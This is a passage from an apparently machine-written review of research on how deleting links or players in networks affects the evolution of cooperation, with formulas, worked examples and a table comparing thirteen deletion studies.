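The slope was thus a good guide to which links to remove. In two of the three networks that Meng and Masuda examined closely, the link with the largest slope was the best one to remove. The slope was an unreliable guide to which links to add, and they do not know why. Adding any link to the Barabási–Albert network raised the threshold, but many additions to the dolphin network lowered it.

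Even for removal, the slope did not predict the size of the change. For some links, a small reduction in weight raised the threshold, while removing the link completely lowered it. A formula from Allen and colleagues for large regular networks suggests why. Suppose every player has five links of weight 1 and a sixth of weight w. Then

(b/c)* = (w + 5)² / (w² + 5).

| Weight of the sixth link (w) | (b/c)* |
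|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5.44 |
| 10 | 2.14 |

The threshold is highest when all six links are equally strong. Removing the sixth link concentrates a player's interactions on the other five partners, and strengthening it concentrates them on the sixth, so both changes make partners more likely to pick each other. Although this formula changes one link for every player at once, it shows that extrapolating from a slope can give the wrong answer. The slope at w = 1 is zero, so extrapolation would predict no effect from removing the link, but removal lowers the threshold from 6 to 5.

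Similarly, doubling a single link's weight lowered the threshold for 217 of the 291 links in the Barabási–Albert network, and the change was nearly proportional to the added weight. The slope was therefore probably negative for about three-quarters of the links. A negative slope, taken literally, means that removing the link makes cooperation harder, but every removal made it easier. Meng and Masuda's method still works for ranking links because removing those with higher slopes tends to help cooperation more.

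### Removing five links in sequence

Meng and Masuda then removed five links one at a time, recalculating all the slopes each time and choosing the link with the largest. They compared this with a much simpler rule, which removes the link whose two players have the most neighbours in total. They tested both rules on three artificial networks of 300 players, the lizard network, a company's email network of 167 employees and a network of 202 wild birds.

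Both methods lowered the threshold on all six networks. Choosing by slope lowered it more, but the reduction was only 5 per cent larger on the lizard network and 1 or 2 per cent larger on the others. Counting neighbours could therefore give nearly the same result without calculating meeting times.

Meng and Masuda did not remove five links at random for comparison, so these results do not show how much either method gains from choosing links carefully. They also did not search for the best set of five links, which could be better than the sets both methods chose.

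Removing five links probably has a small effect on a network this large. The random network had 900 links, so removing five lowers its average degree from 6 to 5.97. By the formula for regular networks, that would lower the threshold from 6.21 to 6.17. Removing links between well-connected players may lower the threshold more, but a large reduction would require removing many more links.

The simple rule removes links between the best-connected players. But in the public goods simulations of Jiang and colleagues, where payoffs strongly affected copying, deleting hubs' links mostly harmed cooperation.

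### Removing one direction of a link

An ordinary link lets each player help the other. Su and Plotkin (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions*, studied networks in which some links work in only one direction, which amounts to removing half of each such link. In their model, strategies also spread along these links in only one direction, and players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them.

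One might expect this to harm cooperation, because a player who helps along a one-way link cannot receive help back through it. But on large regular networks with many links per player, if a share p of the links is one-way, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k(2 − p)² / (4 − 3p).

The threshold is k when all links are two-way or all are one-way, and it is lowest when two-thirds are one-way. For k = 30, that mix lowers it from 30 to 26.7. One-way links make a cooperator's neighbours more likely to cooperate too, but a cooperator benefits most from this through two-way links, so it needs to keep some of them.

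Removing whole links would lower the threshold further. Making two-thirds of the links one-way eliminates a third of all opportunities to help. Removing a third of the links entirely eliminates the same number, but also reduces k from 30 to 20 and the threshold to about 20. One-way links have the advantage that nobody loses contact completely.

The choice of direction matters too. In a network of 95 physicians in Illinois, where 80 per cent of links were one-way, the threshold was 10.4 when Su and Plotkin treated all links as two-way. With the recorded directions, it was 8.3 when strategies spread in the same direction as help and 5.1 when they spread in the opposite direction. With random directions, the corresponding thresholds were 9.8 and 8.4.

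When strategies spread in the same direction as help, cycles of three players are especially useful. If A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, cooperation that spreads from A to B and then to C eventually benefits A. Su and Plotkin found that reversing links to create more of these cycles could greatly lower the threshold, and could make cooperation possible on networks where no benefit had been large enough to support it.

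### Keeping the links and changing how players use them

The same kind of calculation can identify changes that leave the network intact. *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (2025) looks for the best neighbour for each player to help. In an example on a Barabási–Albert network, the best arrangement mostly paired donors with recipients who had far more or far fewer neighbours than they did.

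Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, gave each player a link to itself, so that its own strategy can compete with its neighbours' when it updates. Their formula gives a threshold of 4.2 for 100 players with six neighbours each and a self-link as strong as the others. Reducing the number of neighbours from six to four has about the same effect. However, players in this model also play the game with themselves, so a cooperator gets back part of the benefit it provides, which probably explains some of the improvement.

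### Limits of the calculation

The formula for (b/c)* is exact only in the limit of weak selection. In simulations on networks of 100 players, Allen and colleagues found it highly accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent, a reduction other researchers had measured in yeast.

It is less clear what happens under stronger selection. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, concludes that results for weak and strong selection are not comparable and that weak selection largely suppresses the influence of network structure. In the examples in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020), by contrast, qualitative conclusions from weak selection still held as selection grew stronger. Neither result directly concerns removing links, and Meng and Masuda leave strong selection to future work.

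Allen and colleagues also derived formulas for accumulated payoffs and birth-death updating, and *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) extends the approach to group games and more update rules. But Meng and Masuda tested their slope only with averaged payoffs and death-birth updating, so the best link to remove could differ under other rules.

The network must also stay connected. If removing a link splits it, a strategy that starts in one part can never reach the other, so a single cooperator can no longer take over the population. The slope does not show this, because a weakened link still connects the two parts.

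Finally, (b/c)* is a threshold, not a level of cooperation. *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (2023) notes that it concerns only the probability that a lone cooperator takes over. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) gives a related formula for any starting arrangement of cooperators.

Crossing the threshold may change this probability very little. Suppose 100 players have six neighbours each, b/c is 6 and cooperating costs 1 per cent of fitness. To a first approximation, a single cooperator takes over with probability

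1/100 + (0.01/200) × (6 × 14.67 − 98) = 0.0095,

just below the 0.01 expected without selection. With five neighbours each, 18 replaces 14.67 and the probability is 0.0105. Removing 50 of the 300 links has moved the population across the threshold, but a lone cooperator still fails about 99 times out of 100.

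## How payoffs, copying rules and network models change the results

Most deletion studies assume that players add up their payoffs, that links cost nothing, and that a cooperator loses nothing to a defector, as in the weak prisoner's dilemma. Changing any one of these assumptions can weaken or reverse the effect of a deletion.

### Why hubs can lose their advantage

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, suppose a cooperating hub has twenty neighbours, half of them defectors, and a defector has four cooperating neighbours. Which is fitter depends on how the model calculates payoffs.

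| How players count payoffs | Cooperating hub | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 10 | 6 |
| Accumulated, with a cost of 0.1 per link | 8 | 5.6 |
| Accumulated, with a cost of 0.5 per link | 0 | 4 |
| Averaged | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two earn the same when each link costs 0.25. Above that cost, the hub is no longer worth copying.

Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), simulated a participation cost for each link on networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of 8. On regular networks the cost had no effect, because it reduced every player's payoff equally. On Barabási–Albert networks, hubs earned more than other players and spread cooperation only when the cost per link was below about 0.24. Above that, players with many links earned less than players with few, and strategies spread from poorly connected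 players to hubs. At a cost of 0.3, scale-free networks still had more cooperators than regular ones for T up to 1.4. At a cost of 0.6 they did so only for T up to 1.1, and at a cost of 1 they no longer had an advantage.

When links cost 2 or more, about half the players still cooperated after 5,000 generations, whatever the temptation to defect. This happened because poorly connected players lost the least and so kept their initial strategies, some for more than 300,000 generations, not because cooperation succeeded.

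A link cost simply subtracts the same amount from all four payoffs, which would make no difference in a well-mixed population. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, proved that it does matter when players accumulate payoffs and have unequal degrees. If every payoff rises by a constant a, a player with k neighbours gains ak. Under proportional imitation, the probability that player i copies a more successful neighbour j then changes by

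a × (degree of j − degree of i) / (T × the larger of the two degrees).

In the example above, the defector copies the hub with probability 4/30. A cost of 0.25 per link (a = −0.25) lowers this probability by 0.25 × 16/30 = 4/30, to zero.

In simulations for *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2007), Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci first reproduced the high cooperation that others had found on Barabási–Albert networks. Cooperation fell when they subtracted 1 from every payoff. When they added 5, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with massive defection. Averaging payoffs removed this sensitivity to payoff changes but also reduced cooperation to about the level of regular and random networks.

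Luthi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which players accumulate payoffs after subtracting from each one the minimum they can guarantee themselves. Cooperation survived under this rule on networks with very unequal degrees. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is P, the payoff for mutual defection. Most deletion studies set P = 0, which makes the compromise identical to ordinary accumulated payoff. It therefore supports their use of accumulated payoff only if having no partner is worth as much as mutual defection.

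#### Between accumulated and averaged payoffs

In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku moved gradually from one way of counting to the other. Fitness was

α × accumulated payoff + (1 − α) × averaged payoff.

Cooperation declined steadily as α fell from 1 to 0. With fully averaged payoffs, cooperators practically died out once T exceeded 1.2.

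Cooperators still occupied most hubs when α was close to 0, but they often lost them to defectors for a while, so they could not spread cooperation reliably. With accumulated payoffs, by contrast, well-connected players almost never changed strategy and only passed theirs on. Strategies flowed mainly from hubs to other players unless payoffs were fully averaged (α = 0), which reversed the direction.

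### Deletion results that depend on hubs

Perc, Jiang and colleagues, and Ichinose and colleagues all found that deleting hubs or their links harms cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks with accumulated payoffs and no deduction for links. With averaged payoffs or large deductions for links, the intact networks would have had little cooperation at high temptation to defect, so the same deletions could hardly have reduced it as much.

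Tomassini and colleagues ran a related test by reversing the strategies of one to five hubs after the population had settled. About one in six prisoner's dilemma runs did not recover with accumulated payoffs, but the disturbance had no noticeable effect with averaged payoffs. The averaged-payoff result may be weak evidence that cooperation withstands such disturbances, because the researchers reversed players who followed the majority strategy, and at high temptation most players under averaged payoffs would have been defectors.

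Counting payoffs differently would also change whom a cull deletes. Miller and Knowles's culls of the least fit spared hubs because hubs collected payoffs from many links. If players averaged their payoffs, the hub in the example would score 0.5 and a cooperator with a single cooperating partner would score 1, so the hub would be deleted first. If each link subtracted 0.5 from a player's payoff, a hub with only five cooperators among its twenty neighbours would score −5 and be among the first deleted. Culls might keep some of their benefit, since they also helped on networks without very large hubs, but Miller and Knowles did not test either payoff rule.

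The effect of making a network sparser may depend on whether payoffs are accumulated or averaged. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) examined how cooperation spreads from a few initial cooperators. As the average degree rose, cooperation decreased when payoffs were accumulated but increased when they were averaged. Thinning such a network could therefore help cooperators under accumulated payoffs and harm them under averaged ones.

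### Rewiring with averaged payoffs

Rewiring depends less on hubs. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested rewiring with averaged payoffs. They used the linking model of Pacheco and colleagues and a donation game with b/c = 2, starting with 100 players all linked to each other. When the simulation selected a linked pair, the link broke with probability 0.1 between two cooperators, 0.32 between two defectors and 0.8 between a cooperator and a defector. An unlinked pair formed a link with probability 0.0225, whatever their strategies.

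Cooperation survived with both kinds of payoff if links changed fast enough and enough players cooperated at the start. It was only slightly harder to maintain with averaged payoffs.

Because of the lifetimes, cooperators have better partners, which helps them even if having more partners does not. When half the players cooperate, about 87 per cent of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, compared with 29 per cent of a defector's. With the study's payoffs (1 for exploiting a cooperator, 0.5 for mutual cooperation and −0.5 for being exploited), a cooperator averages 0.37 per partner and a defector 0.29. By the same calculation, cooperators lose this lead once about 64 per cent of players cooperate, because defectors then find enough cooperators to exploit. Better partners therefore account for the survival of cooperation but not for a complete takeover.

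Yoshino and Masuda varied several other assumptions:

- **Degrees.** They made some players much more likely to form links, which raised the degree variance V from about 1 to at least the level of a Barabási–Albert network. Cooperation hardly changed.
- **Starting network.** A random network with an average degree of 8 gave almost the same results as the fully linked one.
- **Link lifetimes.** When links between cooperators broke more readily than links between defectors, cooperation survived in a smaller range of conditions.
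- **Update rule.** Cooperation emerged under the Fermi rule and death-birth updating but was difficult to achieve under birth-death updating.

Each result is an average of only ten runs, and keeping a link did not reduce a player's payoff. Masuda had pointed out earlier that rewiring models consider only links that reduce payoffs slightly. If keeping a link takes away more than the link can ever bring in, every player does best to cut all their links.

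#### When no deletion can help

*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) examined pairwise comparison, the family of copying rules that includes the Fermi rule. It found that under weak selection and averaged payoffs, selection does not favour cooperation in the ordinary donation game on any fixed network, so deleting links before the game cannot help. With accumulated payoffs, by contrast, (b/c)* is about 3 on a large star. Yoshino and Masuda's players also used the Fermi rule and averaged payoffs, but their links kept changing and selection was stronger.

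Birth-death updating is a similar obstacle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, cites calculations with averaged payoffs on networks of three to eight players with equally strong links. None of these networks favoured cooperation, and deleting links from one would only turn it into another network of this kind.

Making links unequally strong can promote cooperation where deleting them fails. Chowdhury proved that if a network has at least six players and a path that visits all of them, then for any given b/c above 1, some set of link strengths makes selection favour cooperation. These strengths protect some players from being replaced. A protected player often sends offspring to its neighbours, which mostly send theirs elsewhere. Each protected player and these neighbours come to share a strategy, so a group of cooperators who each earn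 b − c competes with a group of defectors who earn nothing. But getting the b/c threshold close to 1 requires extreme differences in link strength, and on a path of five players the threshold cannot go below 7.

### Hubs and the two measures of success

In simulations under strong selection, fixed scale-free networks usually help cooperation, while in calculations under weak selection they hinder it. Li, Meng and colleagues (2023) confirmed the weak-selection result in *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* by comparing (b/c)* on fixed scale-free and random regular networks.

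Players in this study accumulated their payoffs, as in the simulations of Santos and colleagues that favour hubs, so payoff averaging cannot be the reason. Two other differences matter.

One factor is the number of cooperators at the start. In a network of 200 players with ten large hubs, if each player has a 50 per cent chance of starting as a cooperator, the chance that no hub cooperates is about one in a thousand. But a single cooperator placed at random has only a 5 per cent chance of starting on a hub.

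The other is the strength of selection. In the study by Li and colleagues, a neighbour who earned 10 has a fitness of 1.1, compared with 1 for one who earned nothing. A hub's high payoff therefore gives it little advantage when players choose whom to copy.

When few links are active at a time, the order reverses, and networks with unequal degrees favor cooperation more than networks with nearly equal degrees. Recorded contacts from a conference, a hospital, a school and an office showed the same pattern. A lone cooperator was more likely to take over on these networks than on comparable ones with nearly equal degrees when each snapshot covered 30 minutes or two hours, but less likely when each covered six or twelve hours and so contained more links. In the journal version, Li and colleagues also found the advantage of unequal degrees when players rewired their links.

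Li and colleagues conclude that, by both measures, changing scale-free networks favour cooperation more than changing regular networks do. This does not contradict Antonioni and Tomassini, who compared changing scale-free networks with fixed ones and found that random link changes nearly eliminated cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks.

#### Hubs that rarely change strategy

Hubs can also help under weak selection if they seldom update. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, players averaged their payoffs on networks with an average degree of 6. When all players updated equally often, scale-free networks had the highest (b/c)* of four network types and lattices the lowest. When players updated at a rate inversely proportional to their degree, the order reversed, and (b/c)* on scale-free networks fell below the average degree. Hubs that started cooperating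 then kept cooperating long enough for their neighbours to copy them.

This fits the results for strong selection, where high accumulated payoffs also make hubs slow to change strategy. Unequal degrees seem to favour cooperation when hubs rarely change strategy, whatever the reason.

#### The same deletion with opposite effects

Under weak selection, Meng and colleagues found that (b/c)* is lower when interacting players have few neighbours, and that interactions among hubs generally raise it. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) also reports higher thresholds on networks with more unequal degrees, although the relation reversed when links had different weights. Meng and Masuda's simple rule of removing links between the best-connected players fits this pattern.

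Jiang and colleagues deleted hubs' links too, and cooperation mostly fell. They started with half the population cooperating, let payoffs strongly affect copying, and measured how many cooperated at the end. Meng and Masuda examined whether selection helps a lone cooperator when payoffs hardly affect copying. The two studies also used different games and ways of calculating payoffs, so a direct test would delete the same links from the same networks and measure both outcomes.

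### What the weak prisoner's dilemma leaves out

When S = P = 0, a cooperating hub loses nothing by having many defecting neighbours. If S were −0.5, the hub with ten cooperating and ten defecting neighbours would earn 5 instead of 10, which is less than the 6 earned by the defector with four cooperating neighbours.

The difference also matters for culls and survival thresholds. With S below P, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns less than a defector in the same position, so deleting the lowest earners would remove exploited cooperators first. Culls may still help, as they did in most cases in Miller and Knowles's public goods game, where cooperators can also make a net loss. Jeong and Yu tested their threshold only with S = P.

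Other deletion studies cover more games. Perc also deleted players in the snowdrift game, where deleting hubs again reduced cooperation. Antonioni and Tomassini tested the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and negative values of S, as did Szolnoki and Perc in their companion paper. In relative terms, Antonioni and Tomassini's random link changes reduced cooperation much more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other two games. Masuda found that link costs also reduced cooperation less in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

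Even without deletion, the effect of a network differs between games. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) reports that the stag hunt is the game where spatial structure most typically helps cooperation. In the snowdrift game, lattices can reduce cooperation. The result also depends on the copying rule, so the review *Evolutionary game theory* treats each rule separately.

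### How copying rules and local structure interact

In *Aspiring to the fittest and promotion of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Wang and Perc measured how much the choice of whom to copy matters when S is below P. They used the donation game on a square lattice, with the Fermi rule and little noise. When players compared themselves with a random neighbour, only a few cooperators survived even at b/c = 46. When players strongly preferred to compare themselves with their most successful neighbour, cooperators could survive down to a b/c of about 4.

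This preference helped defectors at first, and the share of cooperators fell to just over 20 per cent in one example. The defectors then had few cooperators left to exploit. Cooperators in the remaining clusters copied their successful cooperating neighbours rather than the defectors at the edge, and the clusters grew. The preference also helped cooperation on random regular and scale-free networks.

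In the extreme case, everyone copies the highest earner. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) studied this rule in the weak prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players. Each player had eight neighbours, either on a square lattice that included diagonals or on a random regular network. The study ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps each for every temptation value.

On the lattice, cooperation stayed high until about T = 1.55. It was 43 per cent at T = 1.60 and 21 per cent at T = 1.65, then fell to 0.02 per cent just above T = 5/3. On the random regular network, it was about 92 per cent up to T = 1.10, then fell to 19 per cent by T = 1.45 and around 0.1 per cent by T = 1.55. The two networks have the same size and degree, so the difference must come from how their links are arranged.

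#### The shapes that survive

At T above 5/3, the only groups of cooperators left on the lattice were full rectangles of at least three by three players. In a three-by-three block, the centre player earns 8, the players in the middle of each side earn 5 and the corner players earn 3. The most successful defector next to the block touches three cooperators and earns 3T. The block grows as long as 3T is below 5. Between T = 5/3 and T = 8/3 it stops growing but survives, because every other cooperator in it has the centre player as a neighbour and nobody nearby earns more than that player.

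A random regular network has few short loops, so it contains hardly any such blocks. The survivors there were mostly stars, in which a player and all eight of its neighbours cooperate. Both the blocks and the stars contain a player whose neighbours all cooperate.

Cooperation collapsed because these shapes became rare, not because they became unstable. Scattered cooperators raised the payoffs of nearby defectors and kept incomplete shapes from filling up.

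Segovia-Martin did not test deletion, but the shapes suggest how it would work under this rule. If the centre of a three-by-three block is deleted, the side players earn 4 and the corner players 2. Above T = 5/3, all eight then copy defectors who earn more than 5, so one deletion destroys the block. Deleting the centre of a star also destroys it, but an isolated star could lose six of its eight outer players and still survive at T below 2. Deleting stray cooperators near an unfinished block could help the block grow, because the defectors around it would earn less.

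These shapes are stable only because players copy the best neighbour. Under proportional imitation at T = 1.8, a cooperator on the side of a block that compared itself with the most successful defector would copy it with probability (5.4 − 5)/(1.8 × 8), or about 3 per cent, so the block would eventually start to break up.

### The main deletion studies compared

The table lists how each study deleted links or nodes and what it assumed. The last column gives the effect on cooperation compared with the same model without deletion, except for *Coevolution of public goods game and networks*, where the baseline is the 50 per cent share of cooperators expected by chance. Only two of the thirteen studies used averaged payoffs.

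| Study | Deleted | Chosen by | Replaced by | Network at the start | Payoffs | Update rule | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perc | nodes | chance, or highest degree | nothing | Barabási–Albert | accumulated | proportional imitation | little change if random, lower if by degree |
| Jiang and colleagues | links | attachment to hubs | nothing | Barabási–Albert | accumulated | proportional imitation | mostly lower |
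| Ichinose and colleagues | nodes | chance, or highest degree | newcomers and new links | Barabási–Albert | accumulated | proportional imitation | lower, least so with random deletion and preferential attachment |
| Wang, Szolnoki and Perc | nodes | chance | nothing | lattices | accumulated | Fermi | higher at intermediate density, unless T is high |
| Miller and Knowles (2015) | nodes | lowest fitness, or chance | newcomers who prefer fit players | grown from three players, or random | accumulated | proportional imitation | mostly higher if by fitness, mixed if random |
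| Jeong and Yu | nodes | fitness below a threshold | nothing | random | accumulated | proportional imitation | higher share, but far fewer cooperators |
| *Coevolution of public goods game and networks* | nodes | fitness below a survival cost | newcomers with random strategies | random | accumulated | none | higher if r exceeds about k, otherwise lower |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | links between defectors | strategy, after copying | links to random players | random | accumulated | copy the highest earner | higher, but small populations often collapse |
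| Santos and colleagues, *Cooperation Prevails* | links to defectors | strategy, then fitness | links to the old partner's neighbours | random | accumulated | Fermi | higher if rewiring is fast enough |
| Yoshino and Masuda | links, most often between a cooperator and a defector | chance, depending on strategy | links between random pairs | fully linked, or random | both | Fermi, death-birth, birth-death | higher, except under birth-death |
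| Szolnoki and Perc | all but one of a player's links | a change of strategy | random links after a delay | random | accumulated | proportional imitation | higher if the delay is long |
| Antonioni and Tomassini | links | chance | new links at once | Barabási–Albert | accumulated | proportional imitation, highest earner, Fermi | lower |
| Meng and Masuda | one to five links | calculated effect on (b/c)*, or degree | nothing | artificial and recorded | averaged | death-birth, weak selection | usually easier, through a lower (b/c)* |
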